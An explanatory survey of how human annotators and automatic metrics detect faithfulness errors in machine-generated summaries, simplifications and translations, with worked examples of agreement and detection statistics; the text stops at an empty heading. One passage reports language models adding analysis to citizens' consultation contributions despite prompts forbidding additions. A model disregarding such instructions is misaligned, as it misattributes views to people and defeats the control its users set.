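# Human Error Annotation and Automatic Metrics: Which Faithfulness Errors in Generated Text Go Undetected

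## Faithfulness errors and the two ways of measuring them

A faithfulness error occurs when a computer system that summarizes, simplifies or translates a text adds, drops or alters information, so that the output no longer agrees with the original. People find these errors by reading the two texts side by side. This is slow and expensive, so developers also use automatic metrics, which are programs that compare texts and return a number.

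Human annotation and automatic metrics can disagree even on a single sentence. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the source sentence "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2019" and the summary "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021." The summary reads well, but anyone who checks it against the source will see that the year is wrong. A crude metric, the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source, gives it seven out of eight. A correct summary, "Regulators cleared the first Ebola vaccine in 2019", scores only six out of eight because "regulators" and "cleared" are not in the source, so the metric ranks the wrong summary higher. Metrics in use are more refined, but they also reduce the comparison to a number, and one wrong year may have very little effect on it.

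The source is the text a system receives, and the output is the text it produces. A reference is a human-written version of the desired output, which developers use to train and score systems. Simplification makes a text easier to read, for example for children or people with aphasia, without changing its meaning. Summarisation shortens a document while keeping its main information. Translation converts a text from one language into another.

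### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, whereas a statement is factual if it agrees with the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a source passage stating that water has a smell. An output that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful to the passage, while one that repeats the claim about the smell is faithful but false.

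Researchers disagree about how strictly to hold an output to its source. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of metrics on eleven collections of human-labelled texts, judges outputs only against the source, on the ground that what counts as true in the world at large depends on the judge's own knowledge, values and beliefs. This standard is easier to apply, but it counts useful additions as errors. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a news article about the London mayoral election that never gives the year. A summary that adds "2016" is unfaithful to the source, but the year is correct and may help the reader. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are factual and improve the summary. Bao and colleagues still count them as errors of a sort, but label them "benign".

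Papers on this subject use "faithful" and "factual" inconsistently, which can mislead readers who compare them. TRUE uses the two words interchangeably. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) uses "factuality" to mean faithfulness, since it compares each simplified sentence with its source rather than with facts about the world.

The meaning of "hallucination", the most common term, has drifted further. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace it from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source, to current usage, where it often means any fluent but false statement. They imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while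 a researcher working on open-ended question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want researchers to state, for every evaluation, what counts as true, how much of that the model can see, and which authority takes precedence in a conflict. This is simple for a summary, since the source is the only authority.

### Insertion, deletion and substitution

Devaraj and colleagues sort the errors in simplified text into three types and illustrate each with an invented example. An insertion error adds information that is not in the source, as when "I went on a trip last week" becomes "I went on a trip to Alaska last week". A deletion error, or omission, leaves out information whose absence changes the meaning or makes it less complete, as when "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it". A substitution error alters information from the source in a way that changes the meaning, as when a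 shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes a shelter with 200 of each. One output can contain all three types, so annotators in their study rate the severity of each type separately.

Devaraj and colleagues also interpret these error types as failures of precision and recall, two terms from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the output's information that also appears in the source, and recall is the share of the source's information that also appears in the output. In the toy pairs, the first source contains two facts (there was a trip, it was last week), the bagel sentence contains three (a purchase, a bagel, yesterday), and the shelter sentence contains two (the number of cats, the number of dogs).

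| Toy pair | Facts in source | Facts in output | Shared facts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska (insertion) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Bagel (deletion) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Cats and dogs (substitution) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Inserting a fact lowers precision because the output grows but its overlap with the source doesn't. Deleting a fact lowers recall because the overlap shrinks while the source stays the same size. Replacing a correct fact with a wrong one lowers both.

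A simplification is supposed to leave things out, so counting missing facts does not show which omissions are errors. In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) therefore define errors by whether a fact matters. They write F_src for the facts in the source, F_gen for the facts in the output and F_imp for the facts that matter given the purpose of the simplification. They define "loss of informative content" as (F_src ∩ F_imp) \ F_gen, the source facts that matter but are missing from the output. Dropping any other fact is ordinary summarising. They also count a new fact as an error if the reader does not need it, whereas a definition the reader needs is a clarification. The difficulty is deciding which facts belong in F_imp, because that depends on the audience. A technical detail that a language learner can do without may be crucial for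 a non-expert who wants to understand the science.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Studies of summarisation usually divide errors another way, into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source, and extrinsic ones as claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a source reports that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and the output says that China has begun them, the error is extrinsic.

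These definitions can classify the same error differently. One system in the study by Maynez and colleagues called the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article. It also contradicts the article, which would make it intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. The wrong year in the Ebola summary can also be classed either way. Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same definitions.

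Insertion errors correspond roughly to extrinsic hallucinations, a comparison Devaraj and colleagues also make. Substitution errors are mostly intrinsic hallucinations, although the category also includes changes that do not contradict the source outright. Deletion errors have no counterpart because a hallucination is something present in the output, so an evaluation that counts only hallucinations does not count omissions.

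*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes yet another meaning of these terms, from HalluLens, a 2025 set of tests for language models. In HalluLens, an intrinsic hallucination lacks support in the information the model received at the time of use, and an extrinsic one lacks support in the text the model presumably saw in training. By these definitions, every statement in a summary that the source does not support is intrinsic, including the Alaska example.

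### Testing a metric against human labels

In meta-evaluation, researchers test whether a metric detects errors by running it on outputs that annotators have labeled and measuring how well its scores agree with the labels. They must first define the labels. TRUE converts the labels in all its datasets to yes or no. Where experts graded summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source, a summary counts as faithful only if every expert gave it a 5.

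*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), on machine translation, distinguishes agreement on individual outputs from agreement on whole systems. A metric can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose system A produces two faithful outputs, which score 0.5 and 0.6 on some metric, and an unfaithful one, which scores 0.9. System B produces one faithful output, which scores 0.2, and two unfaithful ones, which score 0.3 and 0.7. The averages, 0.67 and 0.40, correctly rank A above B, since A produces fewer unfaithful outputs. But within each system, every unfaithful output scores higher than every faithful one, so filtering summaries with this metric would keep the unfaithful ones. TRUE tests metrics on individual outputs for this reason.

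Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. Spearman's version runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with 0 for no relation. If annotators rank four outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the differences in rank (d) are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

This short formula holds only when there are no ties. Annotators who choose among a few grades produce many ties, so researchers give tied outputs the average of their ranks and compute the Pearson correlation of these ranks. If higher labels mean more severe errors and higher metric scores mean better quality, a good metric has a correlation close to −1.

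### Measures for flags and thresholds

Some detectors only flag an output as unfaithful or let it pass. Precision and recall also apply to these detectors, but they count flagged outputs instead of facts. For example, if 10 of 100 outputs are unfaithful, a detector might flag 20 outputs, of which 8 are unfaithful and 12 are among the 90 faithful ones.

- Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 8/20, or 0.40.
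- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of unfaithful outputs that the detector flags: 8/10, or 0.80.
- The false alarm rate, the share of faithful outputs that it flags, is 12/90, or 0.13.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and comes to 0.53. It stays low if either of the two is low.

This detector's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 0.86. A detector that never flags anything would score 0.90, because 90% of the outputs are faithful. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of right verdicts among unfaithful outputs (0.80) and among faithful ones (0.87). This gives 0.83 for our detector and 0.50 for one that never flags anything. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) calls this quantity macro recall and shows that it does not depend on how common each class is. Precision does depend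 on this. If there were 90 unfaithful outputs instead of 10, with the same number of faithful outputs and the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, precision would rise from 0.40 to 0.86.

Some studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the unfaithful class (0.53 in the example) and the faithful class (0.92), which is 0.73 here. Opitz warns that a second formula is also called macro F1, and that the two formulas' results can differ by as much as 0.5.

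Many metrics return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which an output counts as unfaithful. Suppose two unfaithful outputs score 0.2 and 0.6, and three faithful ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.55 catches one error and raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.65 catches both errors and still raises one false alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a metric without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful output scores lower than a randomly chosen faithful one. The example has six such pairs, and all but one (0.6 against 0.5) are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC does not guarantee good results at the threshold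 a user eventually sets, and precision can still be poor where errors are rare.

*BUMP* (2022) is a test set that pairs faithful summaries with minimally altered unfaithful versions. It adds an easier test, which measures how often a metric scores the unfaithful version lower than the faithful one. Suppose a metric gives the faithful and unfaithful versions 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.4 in another. It passes on both pairs, but its AUROC is only 3/4 because the unfaithful summary at 0.8 scores higher than the faithful one at 0.5. A metric can thus rank the two versions of each summary correctly even when no single threshold separates faithful from unfaithful versions across all summaries.

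### Agreement between annotators

All these measures treat the human labels as correct, so researchers also check how far annotators agree with one another. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement, corrected for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In Krippendorff's smallest example, Meg and Owen each mark ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so D_o is 0.4. Together they give fourteen 0s and six 1s. D_e is the probability that two marks drawn at random from those twenty differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095.

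Sixty per cent agreement is barely better than chance in this case, because both raters mostly chose 0; only one of their six agreements is on a 1. The same thing happens with faithfulness labels when errors are rare, because nearly every mark is "no error". For graded labels, an ordinal version of alpha gives more weight to disagreements between grades that are further apart. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means that annotators disagree more than chance would predict. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

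## What human annotators mark and what they found

Devaraj and colleagues checked human-written references for errors before checking the outputs of simplification systems. They took sentence pairs from two widely used collections, Wikilarge and Newsela. Wikilarge roughly matches sentences from English Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia. Newsela contains news stories that professional editors rewrote at four reading levels, and Devaraj and colleagues used the simplest level. Errors in these simplified sentences can affect both the training and scoring of systems.

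### From three votes to one label

Annotators read an original sentence next to its simplified version and gave the pair three labels, one each for insertion, deletion and substitution. They chose from four values:

- 0 for no change of that kind, or a trivial one
- 1 for a change that is not trivial but preserves the main idea
- 2 for a change that loses the main idea
- −1 for gibberish

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Before starting, they had to label ten test pairs that two of the paper's authors had labelled identically, and only those who got at least 75% right could continue. Three workers who passed labelled each pair. If at least two chose the same label, it became the final one. If all three differed, Devaraj and colleagues removed the pair from the results for that category.

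The table below uses the insertion and deletion votes that Devaraj and colleagues give as an example, plus an invented set of substitution votes.

| Category | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Deletion | 2 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Substitution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three workers thought the simplified sentence left something out but disagreed about how serious this was, so the pair has no deletion label. At least two workers saw a problem in every removed pair, because three different labels can include only one 0. The published error rates are therefore slightly too low, but few pairs were removed (about 4% for insertion and deletion and 5% for substitution).

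### Agreement when errors are rare

For the reference sentences, Devaraj and colleagues report an alpha of 0.639 for deletion, 0.425 for insertion and 0.200 for substitution, counting gibberish as the most severe grade. They call these values substantial, moderate and fair, respectively. Under the stricter convention used in the social sciences, all three are too low even for tentative conclusions.

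These values look odd, given that at least two workers chose the same label on 95% or more of the examples. But as in Krippendorff's example, most labels are 0, especially for substitution, so much of the agreement could be due to chance. Suppose two annotators check 100 sentence pairs and agree on 92 of them. If each finds errors in 50 pairs, the disagreement expected by chance is 0.503, and alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.503, or 0.84. If each finds errors in only 5 pairs, the expected disagreement falls to 0.095, and alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.095, or 0.16. In the second case, both annotators mark an error in only one pair, while in eight pairs just one of them does. The low alpha correctly reflects this disagreement about errors, even though nearly all of the 0s are reliable.

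Rarity is only one cause. Where most workers saw an error of some kind, a majority chose the same label 92% of the time for deletion, but only 77% for insertion and 74% for substitution. The categories also overlap. In one medical text, the original sentence reports "no difference" in complication rates, while the simplified version says there was not enough evidence to tell whether there was a difference. Devaraj and colleagues list this pair as an insertion in one part of their paper and as a substitution in another.

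Agreement can be higher when annotators grade a whole text. In *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026), two linguists rated from 1 to 5 how well simplified documents preserved the meaning. Their kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.73. But a single grade does not show which information is missing or wrong.

### Marking spans in translations

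Translation researchers get more detail by asking annotators to mark the exact words that are wrong. One framework for this, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of two EU research projects. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for news translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. Professional translators annotated ten translations of each text, some produced by machines and some by humans.

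An annotator reads the whole document, highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. The accuracy categories include addition, omission and mistranslation, which correspond closely to insertion, deletion and substitution. An omission leaves nothing to highlight in the translation, so the annotator highlights the missing words in the source. Other categories cover grammar, terminology and style. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, a minor one does not change the meaning, and a neutral remark only records a preference. Each error adds points to the score, so 0 is perfect.

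| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (the whole segment is too garbled to pick out errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25. A segment's score is the average of its annotators' scores. Suppose one annotator marks a major omission and a minor grammar error, for 6 points. Another marks the same omission and a minor punctuation error, for 5.1 points. A third considers the omission minor and marks nothing else, for 1 point. The segment's score is (6 + 5.1 + 1)/3, or 4.03. The average takes into account the third annotator's opinion of the omission, which a majority vote would have ignored.

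Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell systems apart. The weight is not an estimate of how much an error harms a reader. The total also mixes faithfulness with other qualities, since five awkward phrases count as much as one major omission.

The accuracy categories are therefore more informative than the total. Mistranslation was the largest problem, and machine translations into German received 4.3 times as many error points for it as human translations. Human translations received more points for additions, with 0.067 per segment into German and 0.110 from Chinese, compared with 0.025 for machine translations in both cases. Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators add words that the source does not support to make the text more fluent.

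The choice of annotators also mattered. For Chinese to English, the system ranking from an earlier evaluation by crowd workers correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. Those workers had compared translations with a reference translation instead of the source text, so their inexperience may not be the only reason the rankings disagreed.

Annotators have difficulty agreeing on the exact span of an error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer summaries. Their spans overlapped with an F1 of only 0.20 or 0.34, depending on how strict the matching was.

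### Errors in the reference simplifications

Devaraj and colleagues used severity labels instead of spans. These labels show how often the references in Wikilarge and Newsela depart from the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of test pairs with each label except gibberish, which accounts for 2.3% of Wikilarge pairs and 0.5% of Newsela pairs.

| Category | Wikilarge, label 1 | Wikilarge, label 2 | Newsela, label 1 | Newsela, label 2 |
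|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 6.3 | 0.3 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| Deletion | 18.0 | 3.5 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| Substitution | 6.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

About 84% of Newsela pairs and 22% of Wikilarge pairs have a deletion label of 1 or 2. For insertion, the figures are about 31% and 7%. Substitutions are uncommon in both.

Deletion errors were more severe in simplifications that shortened the original sentence more. On average, Newsela simplifications labeled 0 for deletion were 1.5% longer than the originals, those labeled 1 were 35% shorter, and those labeled 2 were 50% shorter.

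Devaraj and colleagues also read through the errors and found several recurring patterns:

- **Minor details disappear.** A sentence about a musician's "message-oriented records" names two of them. The simplified version leaves out the names. This is a deletion with label 1.
- **The main clause disappears.** In one Newsela sentence, the creative director of an entertainment company says that you cannot know what a sausage costs to make until you know how it is made. The simplified version keeps only a remark from the end of the sentence: "The company is working on several projects in China and Asia." This deletion has label 2.
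- **A short but crucial phrase disappears.** A Wikilarge sentence from a licence lets users add cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. Without those four words, the sentence wrongly implies that they may add them to the unmodified version too. This is also a deletion with label 2.
- **A speaker or a time appears.** Newsela simplifications sometimes add "experts said" where the original sentence mentions no expert. Another begins with "When he grew up", which is not in the original.
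- **A phrase becomes more specific.** A street that was "a hotbed of dissent" becomes "a place where protest marches are held". The annotators labelled this as an insertion with severity 2, although it could also pass for a substitution.

Devaraj and colleagues could not identify patterns in the Wikilarge insertions because there were too few of them.

### Which changes are really errors

Many of the changes in Newsela may be harmless. Its editors rewrote whole articles and could move information from one sentence to the next. An annotator who sees only one sentence pair will mark that information as deleted from one sentence or inserted into the other, even though the article has kept it. The sausage remark, for instance, may well survive in a neighbouring sentence. Devaraj and colleagues raise this problem but do not estimate how many errors it accounts for. Under the MQM guidelines, annotators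 avoid it by accepting a translation that looks questionable on its own but is fine in the document.

This objection is a better defence of the editors than of the data, because a system trained on isolated pairs isn't given the neighbouring sentence. It can only learn from the sausage example that a good simplification may drop the main clause.

The study also uses "error" more broadly than usual. Devaraj and colleagues explain in a footnote that it covers everything their labels capture, including changes that may be acceptable in some simplification systems. A deletion with label 1 removes a detail that hardly affects the meaning, which is often what a simplification should do. The 84% figure for Newsela includes these minor deletions, so the 43% of pairs with label 2 better indicates how many are faulty, although it too includes sentences whose missing content may appear nearby.

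### Errors that the systems added

Devaraj and colleagues then applied the same labels to the outputs of five simplification systems. Dress and EditNTS use recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence word by word. Access, ControlTS and T5 use the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. T5 was also pre-trained, meaning it learned from large amounts of general text before it learned to simplify. The table shows the percentage of outputs with label 1 or 2, next to the figures for the references.

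| Texts | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikilarge references | 6.6 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Dress | 1.6 | 50.8 | 9.0 |
| EditNTS | 5.7 | 45.0 | 11.5 |
| Access | 9.1 | 40.6 | 26.8 |
| ControlTS | 9.5 | 50.4 | 16.8 |
| T5 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Newsela references | 31.3 | 83.7 | 4.6 |
| Dress | 0.0 | 61.3 | 22.4 |
| EditNTS | 3.4 | 63.2 | 8.3 |
| T5 | 16.6 | 70.6 | 5.9 |

Substitutions were more common in the outputs than in the references in every case except T5 on Wikilarge. Devaraj and colleagues conclude that the models introduced these errors rather than merely copying them from the data. In one example, a village "received its town charter" on its 750th anniversary, but according to the output, the anniversary "was renamed".

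They think the models probably learned to delete from the data. All three systems with outputs for both collections deleted more on Newsela, as the human editors did. But the data can only be part of the explanation, since four of the five systems deleted about twice as often on Wikilarge as the references did. Later language models also delete heavily without any training on simplification pairs. According to *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), two such models had deletion rates of 72.4% and 68.3% on whole Newsela documents, compared with 48.2% for the human editors. These rates include harmless deletions.

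On Newsela, T5 inserted far more than Dress or EditNTS, though only about half as often as the references. Devaraj and colleagues connect the difference between the systems with T5's pre-training, but EditNTS's insertion rate is hard to interpret because 27% of its Newsela outputs were gibberish. T5 also generated its Newsela outputs by sampling, which chooses each word partly at random, and its Wikilarge outputs by beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence. Some of its extra insertions on Newsela may come from the sampling.

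The study also includes a small test on medical texts. A linguistics student annotated ten paragraphs that another system had simplified from reviews of clinical trials. All ten had deletions, five had insertions and two had substitutions. Three paragraphs contained at least one error with label 2.

### Annotation of newer models

The systems in that study predate general-purpose language models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, compared GPT-4 with Control-T5, a fine-tuned version of T5 that had been among the best simplification systems. Three annotators checked 900 outputs from each. They looked for seven types of error:

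- wording that is harder than the original
- sentence structure that is harder than the original
- a change of meaning through wording
- a change of meaning through sentence structure
- a pronoun or vague phrase in place of an important name
- repetition
- hallucination

The annotators found errors in 182 of GPT-4's outputs and 329 of Control-T5's. The gap is wider for faithfulness alone. Without the errors of difficulty and repetition, GPT-4 has 107 errors and Control-T5 has 338. Control-T5's errors included a sentence in which a man "gave birth to his wife". GPT-4's most common error was difficult wording, such as changing "the only female entertainer allowed" to "the sole woman performer permitted".

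Wu and Arase's list has no type for plain omissions, so their error counts leave these out. Control-T5 often cut long stretches from Newsela sentences. In one original, Barack Obama says that children still fail to reach their full potential, even if no mobs now keep young black women from education. Control-T5 kept only the part about the mobs. The annotators found errors in 115 of 300 Newsela outputs by Control-T5. Annotators also rated how well outputs preserved the meaning, from 1 (much of it lost) to 3 (preserved). On Newsela, Control-T5 averaged 1.16 and GPT-4 averaged 2.66. The Newsela references averaged 1.67, which is consistent with the many deletions that Devaraj and colleagues found in Newsela.

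The annotators discussed the errors until they agreed, in sessions totalling about 24 hours, so no agreement figure exists for the errors. For the ratings, Wu and Arase tried alpha and two similar measures but found them unusable because the annotators agreed so often on mostly yes-or-no judgements, so they report the share of identical ratings instead. For meaning preservation, all three annotators gave the same rating to between 58% and 87% of outputs, depending on the system and the data.

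Smaller language models can still reverse the meaning of a sentence by changing one word. In *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (2025), a Llama model asked to simplify the Spanish word "desequilibrado" (unbalanced) replaced it with "equilibrado" (balanced).

Vendeville and colleagues collected 2,659 annotations of sentences from scientific abstracts. The simplified versions came from a 2024 competition in which all the systems used language models. Their taxonomy has 14 types of error in four groups: fluency, alignment with the requested format, information and simplification. Annotators found at least one error in 69% of cases. The most common were:

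- loss of informative content, in 19.6%
- out-of-scope generation, such as an opinion about the source or extra information, in 15.7%
- faithfulness hallucination, which contradicts the source, in 13.5%
- overgeneralisation, in 11.5%

Wu and Arase's figure for GPT-4 is only 20%, but the two rates are not comparable because Vendeville and colleagues also count punctuation and formatting errors, use more technical sources, and include outputs from many systems.

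Vendeville and colleagues' annotators often disagreed. When five of them labelled an additional 104 sentences, their agreement by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.38 for fluency errors and 0.26 for simplification errors. For information errors it was only 0.02, barely above chance.

The definitions may be partly responsible. Vendeville and colleagues define overgeneralisation, a simplification error, as a vaguer wording that makes the output contradict the source. But any contradiction of the source is also a faithfulness hallucination, which is an information error. The annotation guide also uses three of the same examples for overgeneralisation and loss of informative content. In one, aspirin made heart attacks less likely among study participants over 50 but not among younger ones. The simplification, "It reduces the risk of heart attack," loses information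 and is also too general.

The definitions can change further when others adopt the taxonomy. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025), an entry in the following year's competition, gives the categories to a language model as a checklist. "Random generation" originally meant a random string of words or numbers. The checklist uses it for content unrelated to the source, which is closer to what Vendeville and colleagues call "topic shift".

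Clinical trial summaries show a different pattern of errors. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise trial records for doctors, patients and insurers, using only the information in the record. One annotator graded 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. Their second-lowest average was 2.29 for factual accuracy, which covers numerical results such as effect sizes and percentages. They averaged 2.71 on selective reporting and 2.73 on the handling of statistics.

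These results are preliminary. Only 51 of the models' 1,800 summaries were graded, and with one annotator there is no way to tell whether someone else would have given similar grades. The standard is also strict. The models received only seven fields from each record, so a correct explanation of how a drug works counts as unsupported if those fields do not contain it.

Williams also cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries. This rate is lower partly because the study counted sentences instead of grading whole summaries. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 14% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

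Additions are the main problem in some tasks but not in others, so an error rate from one task is a poor guide to another. In an exploratory study of 80 summaries of software bug reports, *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan and colleagues, 2026) found missing information in 47.9% and fabricated content in 12.3%. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) studied language models that rewrote citizens' contributions to public consultations. Annotators who corrected the rewrites attributed 72% of the errors to analysis or conclusions that the models had added, even when the prompt forbade additions. Such additions could attribute arguments to citizens who never made them.

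### Human and model summaries compared

Most of these studies treat human writing as the standard for models, although the Newsela results show that human references can also depart from their sources. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) reports that human summaries were less faithful than GPT-4's. Across five summarisation tasks, it counted 43 sentences with hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones. Two of the tasks accounted for 108 of the 151. On the other three, the totals were 29 for GPT-4 and 43 for the human writers.

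In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources were Chinese novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws. Three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without knowing who or what had written it. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of each model on informativeness and faithfulness, but the annotators found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent than the human ones. The annotators agreed well on faithfulness (alpha 0.72 to 0.78).

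Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also used four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and check each one. Human summaries again scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores measure factuality more than faithfulness, because a claim could pass with support from either the source or the web. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated human writers by checking claims only against the source, which makes correct background added by a journalist look like hallucination.

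They tested this explanation by repeating the checks without the web. On the scientific papers, whose human summaries are news articles for the general public, the human score fell to 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741, so background information does seem to explain the difference there. But on the other four collections, human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher than the models' average, so the stricter standard alone cannot explain why the 2023 study favoured GPT-4.

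The quality of the older human summaries is another possible reason. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that annotators often rate the reference summaries in well-established datasets poorly, including for consistency with the source. Source length may also matter. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had language models rate summaries of scientific papers, the human summaries led in faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.57 for the longest third.

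Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also asked 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools, in case the models had seen the published ones in training. The human lead in faithfulness grew on all five collections, for example from 0.37 to 0.45 points on the scientific papers. The researchers take this as a sign that the main results understate the human advantage. But the new writers, unlike the original writers, worked from the same detailed instructions as the models, and this alone could have improved their ratings.

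The 2026 study is the stronger evidence for current models because it tests newer systems and its human ratings and automatic checks mostly agree. However, the automatic checks use GPT-5.4, one of the models being compared, to judge whether each claim is supported. The human ratings and automatic checks conflict on the scientific papers. Annotators rated the human-written summaries as more faithful than the models' summaries, but the human-written summaries scored lower on the source-only checks. The annotators may have accepted correct background information that the checks counted as unsupported. Maynez and colleagues raised the same disagreement with the London mayoral election.

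## Word-overlap and similarity metrics

Most papers on summarisation and simplification still score outputs by comparing words. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarisation papers from recent language-processing conferences. It found that 79% used ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference, and 44% used BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words. For simplification, *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) calls SARI the standard metric. *SimpCue* (2026) uses SARI as its primary metric, alongside BLEU and BERTScore, but warns that a valid simplification may differ from a single reference.

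Some recent papers rely on these scores less. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) uses ROUGE and BERTScore only to measure a summary's general quality, and measures faithfulness with other metrics. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports both scores but finds them "wanting" for current language models' responses.

### SARI, BLEU and ROUGE

SARI scores the edits that turn a source into an output. It works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and sorts them into three groups:

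- Added n-grams occur in the output but not in the source. An addition is correct if a reference contains it too.
- Kept n-grams occur in both the source and the output. Keeping one is correct if a reference also keeps it.
- Deleted n-grams occur in the source but not in the output. A deletion is correct if a reference also leaves the n-gram out.

For each group, precision is the share of the system's edits that match the references, and recall is the share of the references' edits that the system also made. SARI combines the two into an F1 score and averages it over n-grams of one to four words. The final score is

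SARI = (F_add + F_keep + F_del) / 3,

usually multiplied by 100. The original implementation uses precision instead of F1 for deletions, and other implementations differ in further details. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, compared two implementations on 16 sets of simplified medical abstracts. One set came tenth with the original implementation and first with the other.

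BLEU comes from machine translation and measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word does not raise the score. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams of one to four words and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and word pairs, and papers usually report them as F1. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

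Exact matching works badly for paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the sentence about cars has the right meaning.

### When the reference contains errors

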